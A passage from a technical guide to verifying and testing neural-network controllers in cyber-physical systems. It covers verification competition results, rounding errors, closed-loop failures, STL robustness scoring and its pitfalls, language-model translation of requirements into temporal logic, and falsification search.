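No tool is best at everything. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor climbs to the right height and stays there. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range of each of the six uncertain variables to 1% of its original width, which left a trillionth of the starting set's original volume. When one tool returns "undecided", another is therefore worth trying.

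The cart-pole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. It has only four state variables, but the network acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, so the tool has to go through 500 rounds, compared with 50 for the cruise control. CORA proved the requirement for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. Readers could miss a reduction like this if a report gave the result as "verified" without the starting set.

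In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure of the reachable states grew too large to be useful. The starting states leave very little margin. In the worst case, the spacecraft starts at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach completed the proof when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

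The navigation benchmark shows how much a controller's training can affect verification time. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, using one of two controllers of the same size. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states. The other was trained on sets that represent uncertainty about the state, with each weight update using the whole set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and about two seconds to verify the second. A team that wants a proof should therefore consider verification when choosing a training method.

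immrax solves a slightly different problem from the other tools. In its model the network adjusts its output continuously, whereas the benchmarks specify that the network acts at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the requirement for a network that acts every 0.05 seconds, and immrax found that the same network violates it when it acts continuously. Both results are correct for their own model, so a proof has to use the timing of the real software.

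None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons, and the equations of motion are known in every benchmark. The verdicts barely changed from the year before, when five tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). But JuliaReach became much faster, cutting the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### Results for networks on their own

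Tools can handle far larger networks when they verify a network by itself rather than one controlling a machine. Each VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

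The largest network in 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, each requiring that the classification of a particular image stay the same when certain pixels change slightly. But it solved only 123 of 200 problems about two vision transformers that each had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed, because the type of network and the size of the input range also matter.

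The 94% figure also depends on which problems were included. Almost a third come from one benchmark about a text classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved all of those. It solved 91% of the rest. On a benchmark of 60 problems, many of them chosen for their difficulty, it solved 38.

In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such cases, and its developer traced the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. The other five, including Vibecheck, had none.

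Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect and more dangerous. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT received full points because no tool found a counterexample, but that doesn't show that all 200 proofs are sound.

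Some benchmarks address this weakness by using problems with known answers. One encodes logic puzzles as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Another contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN made its one error on this benchmark.

A tool can also reach a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox runs the network on many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found comes close to violating it. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound, but the tool answered all 60 problems in one benchmark correctly. A reader of a safety case should therefore ask how the tool reached its verdict and whether a second, independent tool agrees. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that can be checked separately, which would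 remove the need to trust the tool.

### How rounding can void a proof

Most proofs treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

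In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted against claimed proofs, so the number of tools with wrong answers rose from three to five, and SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437.

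Ladner and colleagues point out that allowing a small tolerance on the output changes the problem. A property can be true as written but false with the tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within the tolerance still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

Rounding can invalidate a proof about a real vehicle in two ways. The verifier's rounding may make its bounds slightly too tight, so that it misses a violation. Or the bounds may be correct for exact arithmetic, but the vehicle's chip computes slightly different values. Some tools guard against the first problem by widening their bounds to account for rounding. For the second, the engineer can prove a stronger property, for example that the score for "brake" exceeds every other score by at least 0.001. This margin must be larger than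 any difference the chip's rounding can cause.

### A network can pass while the loop fails

Katz and colleagues proved several properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose prototype uses 45 neural networks. Each network receives five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and chooses a turn advisory, such as "weak right" or "clear of conflict". The problems in the standard set of 186 once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem, and found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

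Each of these properties concerns the advisory in a single situation, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Every advisory could therefore satisfy the properties proved for its network, and the sequence could still fail to keep the aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the networks and the aircraft together and finds the networks unsafe. In one encounter that it traces, the networks advise a weak right turn nine times and then a strong right turn three times, while the distance between the aircraft falls from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet.

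The result also depends on how the pilot responds. In VerticalCAS, a related ARCH-COMP benchmark, neural networks advise a pilot on climbing and descending. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the altitude difference must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. If the pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the requirement for a pilot who responds with medium acceleration and find a violation for one who responds in the worst permitted way. Both cases use the same networks, so analyzing the networks alone cannot determine whether the requirement holds.

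The loop can fail even when the network is not at fault. At a descent of 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest upward acceleration in the model leaves the altitude difference below 100 feet after two seconds, so no advisory could have met the requirement. The requirement ignores horizontal distance, and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting, so these violations are not near-collisions. An engineer should check whether any controller could have met the requirement before attributing a counterexample to the controller.

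### Proving part of a system

When the whole loop is out of reach, an engineer can often still prove something useful about part of it. One way is to leave the learned controller unverified and limit what it can do. The network proposes an action, a simple monitor checks it, and a simple fallback controller takes over if the check fails. The proof needs a set S of states that contains no accidents and satisfies two conditions:

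- From any state in S, the fallback controller keeps the machine in S.
- The monitor accepts the network's action only if the machine is certain to remain in S until the next check.

If the machine starts in S, it then stays there whatever the network does. This works even if the network is a black box.

The stop-sign rule from Fulton and colleagues fits this pattern. S contains the states from which the car can still stop in time, the fallback is to brake, and the monitor is the inequality that must hold for the car to accelerate. With the braking power, acceleration and timing of the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor allows it to accelerate if the sign is at least 42.8 metres away, which is only 2.8 metres more than the stopping distance.

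If the fallback is itself a small network, the tools may also be able to check S. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests proofs of this kind on control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 problems. A proof that the machine never leaves S covers an unlimited period, unlike the cruise control proof, which covers only five seconds.

The proof still assumes correct measurements, full braking power and a timely switch to the fallback. The fallback must also be acceptable in practice. Needless hard braking is a hazard in traffic, and an aircraft cannot simply stop.

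Another way is to replace the perception system with an assumption about its error. For example, the engineer might assume that the measured distance is always within three metres of the true one, then prove that the car is safe for every measurement in that range. In the stop-sign example at 10 m/s, the car may then accelerate only if the measured distance is at least 14.4 metres, instead of 11.4. In reachability analysis, the tool adds the possible error to the set before it bounds the network's output.

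The error bound itself is unproved, so testers have to measure how often it fails. If the error exceeds three metres in one image out of a thousand and the camera takes ten images a second, the assumption fails about every 100 seconds. A detector that misses a pedestrian altogether has no finite error, so the assumption has to cover misses separately, for example by limiting how many can occur in a row. The proof still makes testing easier because, if the rest of the model is right, an accident can happen only if an assumption fails. The probability of an accident is therefore at most the probability that an assumption fails.

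For simulated images, a tool can sometimes also prove the error bound. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network draws a picture of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools treat the two as one network and check that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best two tools solved 20 of 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. A similar benchmark covers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Several tools proved in 59 of 60 cases that its controller stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula. An engineer can then analyse the control loop using the formula and the margin in place of the network. Like any proof that includes a simulator, both results cover only images the generator can draw.

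### Checklist: prove, prove in part or test

Go through this list separately for each requirement, because a system may allow a proof of one and not of another.

Prove the whole loop if all of these are true:

- The requirement refers only to quantities in the model, such as distance and speed.
- There are equations for the machine and for everything that moves around it, with error margins based on measurements.
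- The network's weights are available, and its inputs are a few numbers rather than an image.
- The problem is about the size of those solved in 2026, with at most a dozen state variables, a thousand neurons and a few hundred control steps.
- A tool finishes on the full starting set, with the real control timing and an allowance for rounding.

Prove in part if the whole loop fails this list but at least one of these is true:

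- A simple fallback can keep the machine safe from every state in which the monitor might call on it. Prove the monitor and the fallback, then test the sensors, the brakes and the switch between controllers.
- The learned part only supplies measurements, and its error can be bounded. Prove the rest of the loop under that bound, then test how often the bound fails.
- A tool finishes only on a smaller starting set. Keep that proof and test the remaining starting states.

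Sampling-based testing is the appropriate method when the requirement can't be stated exactly, when the possible behavior of surrounding traffic is unknown, or when the software is closed and no fallback can override it.

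## Turning a requirement into a robustness score

When a proof is not feasible, testers have to judge the system one run at a time, and they need a program to do this because there may be thousands of runs. A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) is enough to decide whether a run passes or fails. With a few extra rules, the same formula also gives a robustness score. The score's sign shows whether the run passed, and its size shows how far the run was from the border between passing and failing.

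### The grammar and the scoring rules

Every STL formula φ has one of five forms, where "::=" means "is one of":

φ ::= true | m(s(t)) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂

Here s(t) is the state at time t of the trajectory s, and m is any function that turns a state into a number. The second form, a comparison with zero, is called a predicate, and m is its margin. "Speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0, so its margin is 120 − speed. The numbers a and b set a time window, counted from the present moment. All the other words are abbreviations:

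- "φ₁ or φ₂" stands for not (not φ₁ and not φ₂).
- "If φ₁ then φ₂" stands for (not φ₁) or φ₂.
- "Eventually[a,b] φ" stands for true until[a,b] φ.
- "Always[a,b] φ" stands for not eventually[a,b] not φ.

Research papers usually write U for "until", F or ◇ for "eventually", and G or □ for "always".

The score of a formula at time t, written ρ(φ, t), comes from the scores of its parts:

| Formula | Score at time t |
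|---|---|
| true | +∞ |
| m(s(t)) ≥ 0 | m(s(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | the largest value, over all t′ between t + a and t + b, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

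The score of the whole run is the score at time 0.

The last rule applies, for example, to "the car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s until the pedestrian is out of the lane". After four seconds the pedestrian is 0.5 metres outside the lane and the car has not exceeded 0.02 m/s, so the two scores are 0.5 and 0.08, and the smaller is 0.08. After five seconds the pedestrian is 1.5 metres outside, but the car has reached 0.6 m/s, so the smaller score is −0.5. If no other moment gives a higher value, the formula's score is 0.08. The run passes because the pedestrian was out of the lane at some moment before the car exceeded 0.1 m/s.

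These rules go back to *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), which used a closely related logic and scored a predicate by the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the predicate's truth value changes. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restated the rules for STL and used the margin itself as the predicate's score. Donzé and Maler's score therefore depends on how the predicate is written. Rewriting "speed is at most 120" as "twice the speed is at most 240" keeps the meaning but doubles their score, while Fainekos and Pappas's score stays the same.

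### A speed limit for twenty seconds

A standard test problem for falsification tools is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The tester controls the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) and records the speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm), and the gear. One requirement is

always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

By the rules above, the requirement that speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds has a score of 120 minus the highest speed in that window. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compares two runs. Each sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds and the brake at three, so an input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, and the run scores about +0.4. With full throttle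 throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the score is about −0.2, so the run is a counterexample.

Suppose a search program has tried the first of these inputs and a gentler one that peaked at 70. Both runs pass, so a pass/fail result gives the program no reason to prefer either as a starting point. The first input has the lower robustness score (+0.4, compared with +50), so the program can change that input slightly and see whether the score falls further.

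This helps most when failures are rare. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the yearly competition for falsification tools, in which each tool gets ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations per requirement. On a version of this speed limit where each tool could choose the shape of its inputs, random inputs never produced a violation. ForeSee, which searches for inputs that lower the score, found a violation in eight of its ten trials. Three other tools that use the score found none, so the score's usefulness depends on how the tool searches.

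### Two guarantees, with proofs

The first guarantee is that the sign is correct. If the score is above zero, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is below zero, the run violates it. The proof starts with predicates and works up through the rules:

- For a predicate, the score is the margin, so the claim is true by definition.
- "Not" swaps true and false, and it also swaps positive and negative.
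- For "and", if the smaller of two scores is positive, both are, so both parts hold. If the smaller is negative, that part fails, and so does the whole.
- "Always" is "and" applied to every moment in the window. "Or" and "eventually" work the same way with the larger score, and "until" combines the two.

The second guarantee is that the score changes no faster than the trajectory. Take two trajectories, s and s′, and suppose that no predicate's margin differs between them by more than δ at any time. Then their scores differ by at most δ. This is immediate for predicates, and "not" doesn't change the size of a difference. For "and", let the two parts score a and b on s, and a′ and b′ on s′. Then a′ ≥ a − δ ≥ min(a, b) − δ, and the same holds for b′, so

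min(a′, b′) ≥ min(a, b) − δ.

Swapping s and s′ gives the bound in the other direction. The same argument works for any number of values, and for the maximum as well as the minimum, so it covers all the other rules.

To state this in terms of the trajectories themselves, let d(s, s′) be the largest difference between them in any recorded quantity at any time. A Lipschitz constant is a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If L is a Lipschitz constant for every margin in the formula, then δ is at most L × d(s, s′), and therefore

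|ρ(φ, s) − ρ(φ, s′)| ≤ L × d(s, s′).

The safe radius follows in one line. If a run s scores r > 0, any other run s′ scores at least r − L × d(s, s′), which is positive whenever

d(s, s′) < r / L.

Every trajectory within that distance of a passing run therefore passes too, and by the same argument, any trajectory close enough to a failing run also fails.

For the speed limit, L is 1, because changing the speed by one unit changes the margin by one unit. Any run whose speed stays within 0.4 of the near miss at every moment is sure to obey the limit. L is often larger. In the cruise-control benchmark, where the required gap grows with the car's speed, the margin is gap − 10 − 1.4 × speed. If the gap and the speed each change by one unit, the margin can change by 2.4, so L is 2.4. If a run scores 6, every run whose gap and speed stay within 2.5 metres and 2.5 m/s of it at every moment is also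 sure to keep the required gap.

The true radius may be larger than the calculated one. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a quantity x that stays at 0 and must always satisfy "x is between −1 and 2, or x is between −2 and 1". x could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking this rule, but each half of the rule has a margin of only 1, so the score is 1. They prove that with their distance-based predicates the score of a passing run is exact if the formula, like the speed limit, uses only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to a predicate.

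These guarantees have two limits in practice. First, they apply to nearby trajectories, but a tester chooses inputs, and nearby inputs can produce very different trajectories. If a pedestrian starts a centimetre further left, for example, the detector may miss them, and the car may follow a very different path. To extend a passed test to nearby inputs, the tester also needs a bound on how fast the trajectory changes with the disturbances.

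The second limit is that a simulator records the state only at certain moments. Suppose the speed can change by at most 10 units per second and the simulator records it every 0.01 seconds. Every moment is then within 0.005 seconds of a record, so the true peak is at most 0.05 above the recorded one, and the near miss, with its score of +0.4, is still a pass. With one record per second, the error could be as large as 5, and the same score would not prove that the run met the requirement. Coarse records can also produce false failures. Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some counterexamples from the tool FalCAuN, which evaluates formulas only at widely spaced moments. If a requirement says that something must eventually happen, and it happens only between two of those moments, the tool reports a violation that did not occur.

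### A score of exactly zero

Neither guarantee covers a score of zero. A run that peaks at exactly 120 satisfies "speed ≤ 120" and violates "speed < 120", but it scores zero on both. Published versions of the transmission benchmark differ on this point, with "≤" in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues and "<" in Khandait and colleagues.

Testers therefore need a convention for a score of exactly zero. Donzé and Maler count it as satisfied, which suits predicates with "≥" but gives the wrong answer for their negations. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), a method for regulators who test robots without access to the software, also counts zero as satisfied. For a safety case, it is more cautious to count scores above zero as passes and scores below zero as counterexamples, and to examine runs that score exactly zero by hand.

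Exact ties can come from rounding. One competition benchmark requires the throttle angle to stay below 61.2 degrees. A tool found test inputs just below that limit, but they were rounded to 61.2 in the results file, so the checking program rejected them as invalid.

### When a high score means that nothing was tested

Another requirement for the same car has the form "if … then":

if always[0,30] (engine speed < 3000), then always[0,4] (speed < 35).

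Since "if φ₁ then φ₂" means "(not φ₁) or φ₂", the score is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first four seconds. A run in which the engine reaches 4000 rpm scores at least +1000, even if the car is doing 60 after three seconds. Logicians call this a vacuous pass, because the condition after "if" is false and so the rule about the car's speed never applies.

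An average score of +800 over thousands of such runs would be no evidence about the speed rule, even though it looks like a huge safety margin. The same can happen with SMIRK, whose braking rule applies only when the time to collision is below four seconds, so any run in which the pedestrian never comes near the car is a pass. If 10,000 runs passed but the condition came true in only 12 of them, only those 12 tested the rule. A tester should therefore count the runs in which the condition came true and report their results separately.

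The score also steers the search in the wrong direction. A violation requires the engine to stay below 3000 rpm for 30 seconds and the car to reach a speed of 35 within four seconds. The speed affects the score only if 35 minus the peak speed is larger than the engine's excess over 3000, which is impossible once the engine peaks above 3035 rpm. Beyond that point, two runs with the same engine peak get the same score even if one car reached 34 and the other reached 5. The easiest way to lower the score is to use less throttle, but that also slows the car, and a violation needs a fast start.

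On this requirement, random inputs found a violation in every trial of the 2026 competition, after 74 simulations on average. ForeSee needed 108, and Ψ-TaLiRo, another tool that uses the score, needed 187. The tools were free to shape their inputs differently, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the score helped.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem. The result depends on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with safety. If the engineer measures the engine in revolutions per hour, its numbers grow by a factor of 60 and mask the speed even more.

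When two requirements are joined by "and", the score is the smaller of their margins, so a requirement measured in small numbers can hide a near-violation of one measured in large numbers. Suppose the car's speed must always stay below 120 and the engine's below 4750 rpm. A run that peaks at 90 and 4700 rpm has margins of 30 and 50, so it scores 30. The score depends only on the car's speed, which is 25% below its limit, even though the engine is within about 1% of its own.

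### When the score is flat

Some requirements concern quantities that change in jumps. One transmission requirement is that whenever the car shifts into first gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. Gears are whole numbers, so a tester might write "the gear is 1" as 0.5 − |gear − 1| ≥ 0, which scores +0.5 in first gear and −0.5 in second. If the car starts in first gear, the scoring rules give +0.5 for every run that passes and −0.5 for every run that fails, so the score contains no more information than the verdict. A run that leaves first gear after 2.6 seconds scores the same as one that stays for 20, and small changes to the throttle usually don't change the score.

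A flat score does little harm when failures are common. For the same rule about second gear, random testing found a violation after about four simulations. For first gear, it found one in only one trial out of ten, and Ψ-TaLiRo never found one.

The competition tool ATheNA lets an engineer combine the automatic score with a hand-written one. For the rules about first and fourth gear, its developers gave the automatic score a weight of zero. Their hand-written score for first gear rewards inputs whose first three throttle settings are close to 35%, 0% and 50%, with as much braking as possible. They worked this out by studying the model, which someone with a true black box can't do. ATheNA succeeded in five of ten trials for first gear and in none for fourth gear, where random inputs succeeded in three. A hand-written score directs the search toward the failure the engineer expects, and that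 expectation may be wrong.

Donzé and Maler propose a different remedy for requirements about timing, called time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. A predicate's score becomes how long it will keep its current truth value, negated if it is false, and the other rules stay the same. The condition "first gear lasts for 2.5 seconds from now" then scores 0.1 for a stay of 2.6 seconds and 17.5 for a stay of 20 seconds. The tester has to apply this score to that condition alone, because over the whole formula the smallest value comes from the instants around a gear change, when some predicate is always about to switch. Every run that shifts into first gear would then score close to zero.

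### Repairing the score, and what it costs

The simplest remedy for mismatched scales is normalisation, which divides each margin by a typical size for that quantity, such as its limit. For example, suppose a run tested against the "if … then" requirement peaks at 3200 rpm and reaches a speed of 30 in the first four seconds. The original score is the larger of 200 and 5, so the engine margin determines it. After division by 3000 and 35, the score is the larger of 0.07 and 0.14, so the speed margin determines it. The sign stays correct because the divisors are positive. Corso and colleagues point out that the tester needs the range of each quantity and may not know it in advance. Normalisation also does not help with flat scores, and the result is no longer in units that an engineer can interpret directly.

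Smooth approximations address a different weakness. Because the ordinary score depends only on the worst moment, it can suddenly change direction when a different moment becomes the worst. A smooth version replaces the smallest of the values m₁, …, mₙ with

−(1/k) × ln(e^(−k m₁) + … + e^(−k mₙ)),

where a larger k gives a closer match. This value is never above the true minimum and is at most ln(n)/k below it. With 2,000 records in 20 seconds and k = 10, the error can reach 0.76, which is more than the +0.4 of the near miss, so a run that passes might get a negative score. Raising k to 100 cuts the error to 0.08 but brings back most of the sharp turns. The main benefit is that an optimiser can calculate the slope of the score, and as Corso and colleagues note, using this to improve the inputs means relaxing the black-box assumption.

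Averaging the margin over every moment lets the score reflect changes that a worst-moment score would miss. But a plain average can be positive when the requirement is violated. A car that drives at 60 for 19 seconds and at 125 for one second has an average margin of 56.75, even though it broke the limit of 120. To avoid this error, the score has to average violations separately whenever there are any. Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, one of the alternatives that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list, does this. Its size doesn't give the margin at the worst moment, so the safe radius derived above does not apply to it.

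Averaging over many runs carries a similar risk. For each requirement, Sakano and colleagues calculate the sum of the scores over all runs, the worst score, and the average score of the failing runs. They used these figures to retrain a driver for a racing game and a controller for a small mobile robot. The sum improved for all six requirements, but the worst score and the average score of the failing runs improved for only three. Someone who saw only the sums would have concluded that safety had improved for all six. Sakano and colleagues also warn that scores for different formulas are not on a common scale. Their method still allows a weighted total across requirements, but each weight then reflects the units of the score as well as the importance of the requirement.

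ForeSee avoids comparing different quantities. Its mixed score uses numbers for one chosen part of the formula and only true or false for the rest. For "φ₁ or φ₂" with φ₁ chosen, the score is +∞ if φ₂ holds and the score of φ₁ otherwise. In the engine example, if the tool chooses the speed rule, every run that exceeds 3000 rpm scores +∞, and every other run scores 35 minus its peak speed. Vacuous passes no longer look like ordinary ones, and engine speed can't outweigh car speed. The score's sign is correct whichever part the tool chooses.

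The choice still affects how well the search works, and ForeSee must use simulations to learn which part gives the best guidance. The bandit method of Zhang and colleagues uses a similar idea. It switches between the parts of a formula according to how much progress each has allowed, and changes of units hardly affect it. A mixed score also no longer provides a safe radius, because it jumps to +∞ as soon as the other part holds, even narrowly.

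ForeSee found a violation of the first-gear rule in all ten trials, using 34 simulations on average. The mixed score separates runs that never shift into first gear, which score +∞, from runs that shift into first and stay there, which score +0.5, although it can't turn whole-numbered gears into a smooth quantity. That separation may explain part of the success, but the tools also differ in how they search.

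A tester can use any of these scores to guide a search, as long as the ordinary score or a true-or-false check decides whether a run has failed. Only the ordinary score should appear in a claim about margins.

### When the formula is wrong

All of this assumes that the formula expresses what the engineer meant, which is easy to get wrong. In the near miss from the transmission example, the car exceeded 120 shortly after the 20-second window closed, so the run got a positive score. That score is correct if the engineer wanted a limit only for the first 20 seconds. But if the engineer wanted a limit for the whole drive and copied the window from another requirement, the run is a dangerous failure. No search algorithm can detect this mistake, because it uses the formula to define failure.

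Engineers increasingly have language models write the formulas. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), this is now the most common approach to automatic translation from English, and it outperforms earlier neural translators. The models have to get the logical structure right, connect each phrase to the right signal, and convert the numbers. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give an example that needs all three. A requirement to be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes

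eventually[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89),

with times in seconds, altitude in metres and speed in metres per second.

English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing translators handled a formula's structure reliably but had trouble connecting the formula to the states of a particular system. They studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL without numerical signals. *GinSign* (2025) measures this gap for an older translator, NL2TL, which got the structure right in 95% to 99% of cases in three test domains. Only 46% to 60% of its formulas were still correct when every predicate also had to match the system's own signals.

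STL adds numbers and units, and the results are worse. Ye and colleagues had people check three models' translations of 100 English requirements and accept any formula with the right meaning. Claude Opus 4.7 and the team's own small, specially trained model each got 53 right, and DeepSeek-V4 got 50. The general-purpose models often added operators that the requirement did not call for, converted numbers wrongly or confused one signal with another. Stronger models have come out since and will probably make fewer of these mistakes.

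The kind of error matters more than the rate. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies 137 errors from a set of failed translations, some of which had several. Only two were syntax errors, which a program would reject automatically. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true on a run that violates the requirement. The last type is the most dangerous, because the tests pass and nobody has a reason to recheck the formula. A formula that is too strict produces false counterexamples, and an engineer who investigates them will find the mistake.

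Some errors begin in the English. "Within ten seconds the car reaches the stop line and stays below 30" has at least two readings:

- eventually[0,10] (at the line and speed < 30)
- eventually[0,10] (at the line) and always[0,10] (speed < 30)

The first allows the car to race towards the line and slow down just before it. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) asked ChatGPT to list all the readings of five ambiguous sentences. Eleven of the 14 formulas it returned matched a reading the researchers had identified by hand. In most of the others, ChatGPT attached a condition to the wrong time interval. Better models can list the readings more reliably, but only the person who wrote the requirement knows which one they intended.

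One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates this with a judge that scores the match, and withholds any formula that scores below a threshold. It accepted one formula whose back-translation applied the rule "at all times" and placed the response between 12 and 50 time units later. It withheld another whose back-translation applied the rule only between 3 and 12 time units from now, because the judge scored its timing 40 out of 100. An engineer then has to write the withheld formulas by hand. The check can also miss errors, since the judge may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the translator did.

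An engineer can check any formula with less effort by making up a few short trajectories, deciding by hand which should pass, and running the formula on them. English and Walker's benchmark includes sample trajectories for this purpose. For the speed limit, four are enough to catch most mistakes: one that peaks at 119, one that peaks at 121 after ten seconds, one that touches exactly 120, and one that reaches 130 after 21 seconds. To label the last two, the engineer has to decide whether exactly 120 is allowed and whether the limit still applies at 21 seconds. A requirement with "if … then" also needs a trajectory in which the condition never comes true, so that readers of the results know what a vacuous pass looks like.

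## Setting up the tests and searching for failures

Once every run has a score, a program can search for failures by looking for the input with the lowest score. The tester first has to describe every possible test as a list of numbers, and this step can matter more than the choice of search algorithm.

### Turning signals into numbers

A throttle pedal has a position at every instant, so even a short drive contains infinitely many positions. Testers set the pedal only at a few moments, called control points, and use a fixed rule to fill in the positions between them. A piecewise-constant input holds each value until the next control point and then jumps. A piecewise-linear input moves between the values in a straight line, and other inputs follow a smooth curve through them.

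Khandait and colleagues report results for two versions of the automatic-transmission benchmark. Each team chose the shape of its inputs in one version, while the other required piecewise-constant inputs with at most one jump every five seconds. The choice greatly affected how easily random search could violate the rule that a car must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With free-form inputs, random search violated the rule in one of ten trials, after 923 simulations, whereas with piecewise-constant inputs it did so in all ten, after about 20 simulations on average. Across all ten trials, that is roughly one violation per 14,000 simulations with free-form inputs, compared with one per 20 with piecewise-constant inputs.

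Ψ-TaLiRo and ARIsTEO, two tools that use much more sophisticated search methods, also went from no successes to ten. This is probably because the car leaves first gear early only after a sudden change of throttle, which is rare in smooth curves like those Ψ-TaLiRo generates. The effect was the opposite for the same rule about second gear, where random search needed about four free-form inputs but 74 piecewise-constant ones. Neither input shape is better in general, so it is worth running each search with at least two shapes.

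More control points allow more kinds of behaviour but make the test space much larger. With five possible settings for each number, an input of ten numbers has about ten million combinations, while the 40-number input of another benchmark, in which five cars follow one another, has about 10²⁸. Allowing fewer settings shrinks the space but makes some failures impossible to find. The tool FalCAuN, for example, used only 0%, 50% and 100% throttle on the transmission, so it could not have found a failure that requires holding the pedal at 35%.

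Extreme input values are especially worth testing. To break the speed limit of 120 in the first 20 seconds, the car needs full throttle and no braking almost throughout, and random search found no violation in 15,000 inputs. In the ten-number version of this test, setting the first four throttle values to their maximum and the first two brake values to zero is enough to break the limit. A search that picks only the highest or lowest setting for each number would therefore succeed about once in 64 attempts. The search in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) starts with random combinations of extreme values, which often violate simple requirements quickly.

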